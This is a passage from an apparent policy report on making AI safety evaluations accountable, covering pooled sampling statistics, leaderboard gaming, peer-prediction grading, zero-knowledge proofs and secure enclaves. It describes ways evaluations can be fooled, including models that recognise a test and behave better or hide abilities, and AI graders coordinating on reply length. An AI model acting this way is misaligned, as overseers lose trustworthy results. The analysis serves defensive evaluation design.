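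In the part of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two grading models disagreed with people in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, and were usually more lenient. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up with a joint test of whether agents leak data during ordinary tasks.

In July 2026 the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed *Best Practice*, its first guidance for outside evaluators. It says that evaluators who want to compare results should always grade replies in the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their purpose, since a prompt that suits one model may not show what another can do. The guidance also asks evaluators to keep full transcripts and to record the model's version, its settings, the code and the company that hosts the model,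 which may run a compressed or misconfigured copy that performs worse than the original.

The guidance would help evaluators A to E keep comparable records, but it does not cover their main test because it leaves out tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also leaves out most of the special problems of testing agents and the interpretation of results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will next pay particular attention to agents. The guidance is also only advice, and it does not say which institute must explain itself, or to whom, if two publish conflicting results.

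### When rival developers test each other

Developers can also evaluate each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists four OpenAI models and two Anthropic ones, and notes that both companies temporarily eased external safeguards for the tests. Anthropic judged two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as its own. It found "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

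A rival AI company has the expertise and computing power that many evaluators lack, and its report is more believable when it contains good news about a competitor. But when two companies test each other's models, each knows that the other is about to publish a report on it, so both have a reason to be lenient. Either could also decline to repeat the exercise. Reciprocal tests are a useful addition to independent ones, as long as someone else chooses the tests and receives both reports before publication.

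Their results also need careful labels. A test with relaxed safeguards shows what a model might do if its outer protections failed. Its results cannot be combined with results from the version customers use, just as the filtered test version in the running case cannot stand in for the customer version.

### Pooling five sets of 600 requests

If none of *n* replies gives harmful help, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate of harmful help is below about 3/*n*. An evaluator with only its own 600 replies can claim a rate below about 0.5 percent, while all 3,000 replies together support the developer's claim of 0.1 percent.

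The larger claim depends on facts that no evaluator can confirm from its own 600 replies. As lead auditor, A has to vouch for them, so it should check the following before it signs:

- All five evaluators tested the same model, with the same filters and host. If E tested another version, the remaining 2,400 replies support a limit of only 0.125 percent, and the developer's claim is unproven.
- They used the same settings, including temperature and any instructions that the model received before the request.
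- They drew the same kinds of request. Suppose E alone sent requests in Korean, and the model helps with 0.4 percent of those and none in English. The overall rate is 0.08 percent, so the claim is true on average while Korean speakers get harmful help at four times the claimed rate. E would still have a 9 percent chance of seeing 600 clean replies.
- The requests were independent. If an evaluator reworded 60 requests ten times each, its 600 replies may be worth little more than 60, which would support a limit of only about 5 percent.
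- They graded by the same rules and counted alike. A request that timed out is not a clean reply, and A should count the overlapping requests that it used to compare graders only once.

A claim that covers each language separately needs 3,000 clean replies in each. If one of the 3,000 replies is harmful, the limit rises to about 0.16 percent, and the evaluators would need about 4,750 requests in total, with no further harmful replies, to bring it back to 0.1 percent. A should decide before testing whether to allow such an extension. Otherwise the evaluators could keep sending requests until they got a result that favored the developer by chance.

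Readers need these details too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to disclose the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators should state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding should lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, A could state in its signed statement that the 0.1 percent limit expires as soon as the developer changes the filter.

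### Rules for disagreement

Evaluators' results sometimes differ only by chance. If the model's true rate of harmful replies is exactly 1 in 1,000, each evaluator has a 12 percent chance of finding two or more in 600 requests, and there is a 48 percent chance that at least one of the five will. Pooling the counts is the right way to handle differences due to chance, as long as the conditions above hold.

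A real disagreement is harder. Suppose each evaluator has finished all of its work and must say whether the model is acceptable. Each wrongly fails 5 percent of sound models and wrongly passes 30 percent of faulty ones, and their errors are independent. The lead auditor could combine the five verdicts in several ways:

- Average: each evaluator gives a risk score, and the model fails if the average is above the pass mark.
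- Majority: the model fails if at least three evaluators fail it.
- Worst finding: the model fails if any evaluator fails it.
- Published dissent: the majority decides, but if only one or two evaluators fail the model, they publish their reasons and the regulator investigates. Suppose the regulator reaches the right answer 90 percent of the time.

The results depend heavily on whether all five methods can detect the fault or only one can. In the running case, only C compares the test version with the customers' version, so the other four can fail the model only by accident. The table covers both situations. Its last column assumes that a needless delay costs $10 million, a missed fault $100 million and an investigation $500,000. It also assumes that one model in ten is faulty, and that half of the faults are visible to only one evaluator.

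| Rule | Sound models wrongly failed | Faults missed when all five can see them | Faults missed when only one can see them | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.01% | 12% | 99.7% | $5.6 million |
| Majority | 0.1% | 16% | 99% | $5.8 million |
| Worst finding | 23% | 0.2% | 24% | $3.3 million |
| Published dissent | 2.4% | 1.8% | 32% | $2.0 million |

(The figures for the average assume that scores vary around their true value in a bell curve.)

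Averages and majorities work tolerably well when all the evaluators are looking at the same thing, but they almost always hide a fault that only one specialist had the means to find. They are therefore a poor match for evaluators whom A chose because they work differently. The worst-finding rule preserves the specialist's finding, but it wrongly fails nearly a quarter of sound models, and a developer would soon look for evaluators who never object.

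Published dissent is cheapest here because a lone objection leads to an investigation instead of an automatic failure. But if the regulator's investigations were right only 60 percent of the time, the cost would double to $4.0 million, and the worst-finding rule would be cheaper. The illustration also assumes independent errors, which evaluators who share tools will not have. Because the advantage depends on the investigation, a scheme should name the official who must answer each dissent and set a deadline for a written reply. Where the details are dangerous, the public version can be limited to the dissent's existence and subject.

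### Leaderboards that anyone can vote on

Some evaluations combine votes from the public. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, it should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the time.

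Open voting tests models on a huge variety of real questions, but voters reward answers they like, which may not be accurate or safe. Voters don't have to explain their choices, so accountability rests with the site's operators and their rules for developers.

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, criticized those rules. It reported that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average, by luck alone. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30 percent. Developers can use such data to train models for the kinds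 of questions that voters ask.

The operators replied that their policy on testing unreleased models was public, that every developer could submit more models, and that the study contained errors, but they accepted a recommendation to change how often the site shows each model. Allowing every developer to submit 27 versions still does little for one that can afford to build only two. The remedy is the same register of evaluations that would stop a developer from shopping among auditors. The site would publish the number of versions tested and rate the released one on new votes only.

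The version of Llama 4 that reached second place on the Arena was an experimental model, tuned for conversation, that differed from the one Meta released to the public. When the Arena tested the public version, it came 32nd. The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their policy. Thousands of voters had compared the models, but none could have known which version they were judging.

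### Supervised community benchmarks

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, which combines open participation with supervised tests modeled on school and professional exams. Contributors write questions and keep them secret until the test. Other participants review them, and better questions count for more in the final score. Models take the test under controlled conditions. The organizers then retire the questions and publish them so that outsiders can look for mistakes. Contributors and reviewers build reputations that affect their influence.

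Delayed publication is the most useful part of this design. Keeping the questions secret until a fixed date stops developers from studying them in advance and keeps them out of training data, where public tests soon end up. The authors also know that critics will eventually read the questions, whereas a permanently secret test would hide careless work. The supervisors still have to prevent leaks and keep discredited contributors from returning under new names. Questions about biological weapons could not be published at all, so a small group of security-cleared reviewers would have to check them instead of the public.

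### Paying reporters for agreement

A community benchmark also has to reward honest graders when nobody knows the right answers. *Peer prediction* does this by comparing graders' reports with one another, an idea Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Paying graders simply for agreeing would again reward those who call every reply harmless.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a scoring rule that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Two graders, B and C, grade some of the same replies and some different ones. They gain a point when they agree about the same reply, and lose one when B's grade for one reply matches C's grade for an unrelated reply. If both call everything harmless, each point they gain is cancelled by one they lose, so they earn nothing.

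Suppose instead that half of the replies are harmful, and B and C each grade 90 percent of them correctly. They agree 82 percent of the time when they grade the same reply and 50 percent of the time when they grade unrelated replies, so they earn an average of 0.32 points per comparison. Grading honestly earns more points than guessing, even though nobody has told them which replies are harmful.

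The rule works badly when harmful replies are rare. If only 1 reply in 1,000 is harmful, two perfect graders will give matching grades to unrelated replies 99.8 percent of the time by chance, so they earn only 0.002 points per comparison. The organizers would have to add many known harmful replies for the payment to encourage careful reading.

Coordinated lying is a more serious weakness. B and C could agree to call the longer half of the replies harmful and the shorter half harmless. Without reading anything, they would then agree on every shared reply and on half of the unrelated ones, and earn 0.5 points, more than the honest graders earned. Two language models from the same company might do this without communicating, since both could react to length.

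Research gives some reason to worry that peer prediction will lead graders to coordinate instead of reporting honestly. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested an earlier form of peer prediction with paid online participants. The players learned to coordinate on reports that carried no information, while most players who were not paid in this way told the truth. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compared peer prediction with occasional checks by a trusted expert. It showed that when graders can coordinate on something easier to observe than quality, the expert must check more work to keep them honest if peer prediction is added than if the scheme uses checks alone.

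A regulator should therefore use agreement between graders to decide what to check, and base the graders' pay on replies it has graded itself. If B and C agree unusually often, it can pick 50 of their shared replies, have an expert grade them, and ask both to explain any they got wrong.

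## Proving that a test was run as reported

An expert who regrades the replies that B and C submitted can correct their grades, but cannot tell from the text which model wrote the replies. Readers have to trust the lead auditor, A, about that. Cryptography and special hardware can replace some of that trust with evidence that outsiders can check.

### From a commitment to a score that anyone can check

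The procedure starts with a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. A *hash function* computes the fingerprint, typically a 256-bit number. Changing one weight in a model gives a completely different number, and nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint under the standard functions. The developer also adds a secret random number to the file before hashing it, because otherwise anyone who guessed the contents could hash their guess to confirm it.

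Evaluators can hash each request into a fingerprint, then hash the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains. For 3,000 requests, this takes 12 rounds. If a critic later asks about one request, its owner can show that it was on the list by revealing that request and 12 other fingerprints, while keeping the other 2,999 requests secret.

A complete test then has six steps:

1. The developer commits to the system it is submitting.
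2. The evaluators commit to their requests and to the program that will grade the replies.
3. They register the run in a public log. A public source then draws a random number that neither side could predict, which fixes the random choices the model makes as it writes.
4. Someone runs the test.
5. That party produces evidence that the committed system, requests and grading program give the reported score.
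6. Anyone who has the fingerprints checks the evidence.

The order matters because a developer that saw the requests before committing could train its model to refuse them, and evaluators who committed after seeing the replies could drop the awkward ones. The random number can also be used to pick the requests from a larger committed pool. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, propose this for American banks, so that a bank cannot choose favorable loans when it proves that its lending model is fair. Their design draws a fresh number from a public source, but they have not yet implemented that step. Their trial used a fixed, published number, and a bank that knew the number in advance could arrange its data to suit it.

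For the running case, the evidence in step 5 should support exactly this statement. The party that ran the test holds a system *S*, a list of requests *x*₁ to *x*₃₀₀₀ and a grading program *G*, such that:

- the fingerprints of *S*, the list and *G* match the three that the parties published before the test;
- for every *i* from 1 to 3,000, *y*ᵢ is the full reply that *S* gives to *x*ᵢ, using random choices that follow from the public number and *i*;
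- *G*(*x*₁, *y*₁) + *G*(*x*₂, *y*₂) + … + *G*(*x*₃₀₀₀, *y*₃₀₀₀) = 0, where *G* gives 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other.

This covers only the test result, "0 of 3,000", but the developer claims "fewer than 1 in 1,000". Inferring that rate from the result requires statistics and a properly drawn sample, and cryptography does not help with either.

*S* must include the filters, standing instructions, tools and sampling settings as well as the weights. The extra filter in the running case is a separate piece of software, so the test version and the customers' version could have identical weights, and a commitment to the weights alone would match both.

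### How a network becomes a set of equations

A zero-knowledge proof can provide evidence that a test was run as reported, without revealing the model's weights. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that the prover first rewrites the entire computation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers.

Take a single artificial neuron with inputs 3 and 2. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If the secret weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂, the equations are:

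- *a* = 3 × *w*₁
- *b* = 2 × *w*₂
- *s* = *a* + *b*
- the pair (*s*, *y*) appears in a public table that lists the correct output *y* for every possible total *s*.

With weights of 4 and −5, *a* is 12, *b* is −10, and *s* and *y* are both 2. Replacing a negative total with zero requires the table because it isn't an addition or a multiplication. The prover has to show that it holds values that satisfy all four equations.

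A large model needs far more committed values. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, counts about 600 billion for one text of 16,384 tokens in a model with 32 billion parameters. That is too many to check one at a time, so the prover encodes the values as *polynomials*, expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1, and commits to those polynomials. The verifier then asks for their values at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a million and the verifier picks from 2^124 possible points, a false polynomial would match the true one with a probability below 1 in 10^31. Additional random masking keeps the answers from revealing the weights.

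These systems do arithmetic the way a clock does, starting again from zero when they reach a fixed prime number. If that prime were 17, then 5 × 7 would equal 1, because 35 is one more than twice 17. A cheating prover could use such false equalities to change the computation and still pass. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, which the sums inside a large model can approach, so Solberg also has to prove that no intermediate value grows large enough to wrap around.

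Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and converting a model to use whole numbers changes its behavior slightly. When Sable converts the 32-billion-parameter model, the converted model's most likely next token matches that of the usual 16-bit version at 86.3 percent of positions. Solberg acknowledges that the proof covers only the converted model. A developer that proves a score for the converted model but sells the original has therefore not proved the score of the model it sells.

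### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs from 2024 to 2026

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues gave the first end-to-end demonstration of this idea for evaluations of many kinds of model. They convert a model to equations, choose a test set, prove that the model gave each answer, and combine the proofs. Publishing the proofs together is the simplest way to combine them, but it exposes every answer. An additional proof makes it possible to reveal only the score, which would suit the running case because a harmful reply might contain instructions for an attack.

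Their largest language model had just 250,000 parameters. Proving a single token of its output took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219-gigabyte file. At that speed, proving a one-token answer to each of 3,000 requests would have taken about 97 days.

Progress since then has been fast. zkLLM, another system from 2024, handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed it at 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. *ZKTorch* (2025) is slower but handles many kinds of model, and it produced proofs for GPT-2, a small language model, six times as fast as an earlier general-purpose system. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* judged that such proofs still needed more research and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them.

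Two months later, Anthropic released FlashProve. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), it lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. Solberg, who has a competing system, reports that FlashProve works on a version of Llama 4 Maverick with 400.7 billion parameters, about 1.6 million times as many as the model South and colleagues used.

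| System | Model and parameters | Proving time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | One token |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion | 388 seconds | One pass through the model |
| ZKTorch, 2025 | GPT-2, 117 million | 599 seconds | One benchmark run |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | A text of 4,096 tokens, without zero knowledge |
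| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds | A text of 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24; by default, the proof checks one token of it |

The machines differed, so the times are only a rough guide to which method is faster. The last column matters more for evaluation. FlashProve's default proof confirms that one token is the model's most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also accepts a shortened reply as valid. In the running case, a developer could therefore cut each reply off just before the harmful part and prove only the harmless beginning. Sable covers the whole reply, including the point where it should stop. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes ongoing work on proofs of full replies.

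Such proofs are now practical for a serious evaluation. If each of the 3,000 requests and its reply fitted into 1,024 tokens, one high-end processor could handle them all in about eight hours at FlashProve's reported speed, assuming that the looser check of the full replies took no longer. With Sable, at 6.4 cents for each text of 4,096 tokens, the whole test would cost about $190. The proofs would fill about 420 gigabytes, and checking them would take one ordinary processor core about 16 hours.

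But a developer that keeps its model's weights secret could not safely use Sable as it stands. Each proof reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that the weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights, but *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model normally. That is tolerable for 3,000 test requests but far too expensive for every customer reply.

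*zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes that a developer can commit to its weights once, when it publishes a model, and reuse the commitment in later audits. The developer can also do less computation if the verifier accepts less certainty. The "lightweight" scheme in the paper that timed zkLLM records a commitment to every intermediate value in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along only one path through the network. This takes much less work than a full proof, but it leaves most of the computation unchecked.

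Even a full proof depends on software that people wrote. Solberg reports that FlashProve's designers verified its protocol with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but only tested the code that implements it. Anthropic would also be among the companies evaluated, so a regulator should have outsiders examine that code before relying on it to judge Anthropic's models.

### How a secure enclave vouches for its software

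A secure enclave, the hardware-protected area of a processor, requires far less computation, but everyone must trust the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets others verify the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the results, producing a report called an *attestation*.

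*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for whoever relies on the report. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer. The fingerprint must match software that the checker already trusts. The report must also include a fresh random number from the checker, so that nobody can replay an old report. If all three checks pass, the evaluator encrypts its requests so that only this enclave can read them, and the developer does the same with its weights. The chip keeps the enclave's memory encrypted, so the company that runs the computer cannot read the requests or the weights.

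A valid attestation doesn't help if the approved software is untrustworthy. A program that secretly sent the developer a copy of every request would still have a genuine fingerprint. Someone must therefore read the code. The code must also compile to exactly the same file every time, so that outsiders can rebuild it and confirm that the fingerprint matches the version that was read.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a full audit built on this method. The developer and the auditor load their encrypted files into an enclave, which runs the test, deletes its memory and publishes the score with the fingerprints of the model and the test. Customers can later use the same model inside an enclave, where each reply comes with a signed record linking it to the prompt, the model and the model's audit score. A customer who gets a dangerous answer could take that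 record to a regulator.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors because the enclaves it used did not support graphics processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about twice as much as running on the same kind of computer without an enclave. The same number of tokens cost 12 cents on a graphics processor without an enclave. If each of the 3,000 requests used 500 tokens, the prototype would take more than nine days and cost about $87.

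Limited memory also forced the team to compress the model. The compressed version answered 51.4 percent of questions correctly on a standard knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the full version outside the enclave, though the two setups also differed in other ways. The enclave can attest that the compressed model was produced from the full one, but not that the two are equally safe.

### Pilots with Anthropic and Google

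In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. The partners used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret tests. A researcher wrote the test code using fake versions of the model and the dataset. After each side had read and approved the code, the enclave ran it and sent the result to the researcher.

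The pilot took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. In a real evaluation, with lawyers and proprietary code, agreement would take much longer. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* also acknowledges that nothing the pilot protected was actually secret.

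In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from 2025. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test prompts. The evaluators were AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI took its prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed. NIST, the US standards agency, also plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations.

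*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) puts the enclave's overhead at under 5 percent, citing Nvidia, which makes the graphics processor. The paper also acknowledges weaknesses. The evaluators could not inspect all of the code that handled their prompts, because rewriting the model to use only public software components would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's services both signed and checked the attestation.

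The last point weakens the test as a model for accountability. Enclaves are meant to protect users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. Here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation, so an evaluator trying to keep prompts from Google had to trust Google in several places. The test would be more convincing if the enclave ran on another company's cloud and the evaluator verified the attestation.

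AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies themselves, so the attestation covers how the model produced them, and AVERI is accountable for the grades. The same would apply in the running case whenever human experts judge whether advice about a power grid is dangerous. The experts can sign their grades, but no proof or enclave can confirm that the grades are correct.

Researchers have published physical attacks on enclave hardware, so a designer should treat an attestation as strong evidence, not certainty, and should be able to reject reports from chips with known weaknesses. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. If the results agree, a forger would have had to defeat every enclave. But each enclave then holds the secrets, so a thief needs to break only one to steal them.

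### Re-running a test and settling disputes

Another approach is to publish the result and let others repeat the computation. If nobody objects within a fixed period, the result stands. If a challenger gets a different result, a referee decides who is right without repeating the whole test.

The two sides first commit to the state of the computation at regular points, then compare their states at the midpoint. If the states match, the error came later, and if they differ, it came earlier. The two sides repeat this on the half with the error and keep halving until one disputed step remains, which the referee can rerun with little computation. For a computation of a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. TrueBit, the system that plants errors to keep its checkers alert, settles disputes this way.

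Gensyn, which is building a network for machine-learning computation, applies the same principle to AI. Its evaluation system, Judge, uses a dispute procedure called Verde, which narrows a disagreement down to a single operation in the model's computation. Verde needs special software to make different processors produce identical results.

Identical results are hard to get because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Graphics processors keep more digits, but their order of addition may depend on the hardware, the software and how many requests they handle at once. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token depends on that one. Two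 honest evaluators could then get different replies from the same model, and the referee could not reliably recognize a cheat.

Gensyn fixes the order of the arithmetic, which usually makes it slower. A faster option is to accept small differences. Solberg describes TOPLOC, which fingerprints a model's intermediate values so that a checker with the same model can confirm that they approximately match. It detects the use of a different model more reliably than a subtle change to the same model.

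Re-execution also requires at least one honest challenger who has the model's weights and is willing to check. The verifier's dilemma makes it doubtful that anyone will check, and the need for weights largely limits the method to open-weight models. In the running case, re-execution would suit the grading program. If A to E all used the same open-weight model to grade replies, anyone the regulator allowed to see the replies could repeat the grading exactly.

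| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave | Re-execution with challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must everyone trust? | The cryptography, the proving software and the conversion to equations | The chip manufacturer, the attested software, and that the manufacturer and cloud company do not collude | One honest and active challenger, the referee, and software that gives identical results |
| Cost | About 40 to 95 times a normal run with the 2026 systems | Under 5 percent extra on a graphics processor, by Nvidia's figure; about double in the 2025 prototype; plus time to review code | At least one more full run for each challenger; disputes are cheap |
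| Largest model so far | 400.7 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size undisclosed, on one graphics processor | Any model that the challengers can run |
| What stays secret? | The weights; the developer usually sees the requests, because it runs the proof | The weights from the evaluator, and the requests from the developer | Nothing from the challengers |

When the model and the requests must both stay secret, an enclave is currently the only practical choice of the three. Zero-knowledge proofs are better when the test can become public afterward and the verifier does not want to trust a hardware company. The techniques also work well together. For example, an evaluation could run in an enclave, and the developer could later supply a zero-knowledge proof for a few disputed replies.

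### Four things that a valid proof does not establish

*The committed system is the one that customers use.* The developer in the running case could commit to the filtered version, pass the test with a valid proof and sell the unfiltered one. South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge individual replies. The developer would then have to prove that the committed system could produce that reply.

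One such challenge to a harmful reply that a customer received would expose the missing filter, because the committed version would have blocked that reply. Other substitutions are harder to detect. If the developer secretly used a cheaper model for 1 percent of replies, challengers would need to check about 300 random replies for a 95 percent chance of catching a reply from the cheaper model (1 − 0.99^300).

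The developer should sign every reply when it sends it. Without a signature, the developer could deny that its model wrote a harmful reply, and a customer could invent one. The developer must also store enough information to reproduce the reply, including the random choices made in generating it. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe IMMACULATE, a system that proves a random sample of replies and keeps a chain of fingerprints for all the others, so the provider cannot change its records later. If the developer uses a model only internally, an auditor would need access to the company's logs.

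A commitment fixes the requests, but it doesn't show that the test is sound or that the model had not seen it. In the lending trial by Uddin and colleagues, placeholder codes in the mortgage data distorted the fairness measure. They found the problem partly because the codes also disrupted the proofs. Less extreme values might have gone unnoticed and produced a valid proof of a meaningless number.

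To show that a model was never trained on the test, the evaluators can write new requests after the developer has committed. AVERI's unused reserve serves a similar purpose if nobody has leaked it. Neither method rules out training on very similar requests. The evaluators should therefore vary the subject and wording of new requests and compare the results with those from older ones. A much better score on the older requests would suggest that the developer had trained the model on them.

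A proof that a test was run as reported does not show that the model was tested at full effort. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual or hide an ability. Scaramuzza and colleagues point to Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. A proof would have confirmed that the software ran as written, but would not have exposed the cheating.

Evaluators can make test requests resemble ordinary traffic and compare the model's behavior under different instructions. A commitment also helps if the developer has to keep the committed system. If researchers find a better way to expose hidden abilities a year later, evaluators can test the same system again, using its fingerprint to confirm that nobody has replaced it.

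*Every run appears in the results.* A model that helps with 1 in 1,000 harmful requests has about a 5 percent chance of helping with none of the 3,000 requests in a test. If a developer secretly ran that test 20 times with fresh random choices, it would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one run with no harmful replies, and it could publish a valid proof of that run alone.

Registering each run before it starts removes most of this advantage, because the public random number arrives only after registration. The developer can still rehearse in private, but it cannot pick the random choices that will count. As with the register of evaluations, A should explain any logged run that has no result. Website security already uses public logs in a similar way. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new website certificates that do not appear in such logs. An evaluation log also needs someone to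 enforce it, such as a regulator that ignores any proof of a run that was not logged beforehand.

### Cryptographic weaknesses that AI has found

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published in December 2026, concerns cryptographic weaknesses that the two companies had found with AI and reported to the US government. The companies consider these weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. They wrote that they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

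It is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect the assumptions behind these proofs. The answer could differ between systems because they rely on different mathematics. Sable and FlashProve rely mainly on hash functions, while zkLLM and the method of South and colleagues rely on elliptic curves. Enclave attestations depend on digital signatures, which often use elliptic curves too. A break in elliptic curves could therefore let someone forge an attestation without harming Sable. A break in a hash function could also undermine the commitments.

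A regulator that plans to accept such proofs should ask both companies, in confidence, whether their findings affect the systems it uses. It should also record which algorithms each proof depends on, so it can identify the doubtful proofs if a weakness becomes public. Developers should keep the committed system and test records long enough to prove the result again by another method. An old proof may remain believable if an independent log shows it existed before anyone could have forged it.

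### Who answers when the proof is valid and the result misleads

Blaming the computer is one of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability, and a valid proof makes it easier. The developer can point out that the mathematics was correct, and A can reply that it checked the proof. Both would be telling the truth about the part of the work that caused no harm. Responsibility should therefore follow the choices that the proof left to people:

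| What misled the public | Who must explain it |
|---|---|
| Customers received a different system | The developer, which stated that they would receive the committed one; A, if it never challenged a reply sent to a customer |
| The requests or grading rules were poor | A, which approved them |
| The requests leaked before the test | Whoever held them; A, if it had not required reasonable security |
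| The model held back | A, if it omitted checks that a competent evaluator would have made; the developer, if it knew and stayed silent |
| Someone hid unfavorable runs | The developer or evaluator that ran them; A, if it ignored gaps in the log |
| The proving software or enclave failed | A, for choosing it and for withdrawing the result promptly; the supplier, for a fault that it knew about or should have found |

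The designers of a proof system cannot be held responsible for how others use it, since they may never learn which model or test was involved. But they should state precisely what a valid proof establishes, and they should have to report flaws in the system to everyone who relies on it.

In the running case, the developer's executive should sign a statement that customers receive the system with the published fingerprint, and give the dates it covers. A's lead official should sign a statement vouching for the requests, the grading and the reconciliation of the log, and attach the result of at least one challenge made through an ordinary customer account. If the customers' version turns out to lack the filter, the developer has signed a false statement, and the regulator can ask A why its challenge did not reveal this.

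## Penalties and liability when an evaluation was wrong

Having to answer a regulator's questions will not make A careful if a bad answer has no consequences. Suppose criminals use the customers' version of the model, which lacks the filter, to plan an attack on a power company, and the blackout costs local businesses $50 million. A had signed a clean report and cannot explain why it missed the difference. A's potential losses depend on who relied on the report and what the law lets them do.

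### What an evaluator can lose

| Consequence | Who can impose it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reputation | Anyone who can show that the evaluation was wrong | Outsiders may never learn of the failure |
| Lost license or designation | The authority that granted it | The authority may have no replacement |
| Fine | A regulator or court, if a law provides for one | The evaluator cannot pay more than it has |
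| Damages | A court, after injured people or customers sue | They must prove fault and harm, and the evaluator may have immunity |
| Refusal to rely on its reports | Customers, insurers, government buyers and platforms | They need another evaluator to turn to |

A bad reputation is a weak penalty on its own, because a developer that wants a lenient evaluator may see a record of missed faults as an advantage. The other four penalties need someone with power over the evaluator. In medical devices, injured people and the courts held most of that power, and it took more than a decade to work. On the web, browser makers have removed a failed certifier within weeks.

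### The PIP breast implants

From about 2002 to 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with an industrial silicone gel instead of the gel listed in its approval file. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was the notified body that had to approve PIP's design file and quality system. PIP hid the industrial gel from TÜV's auditors, and French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. PIP soon went into liquidation, so the women sought compensation from TÜV.

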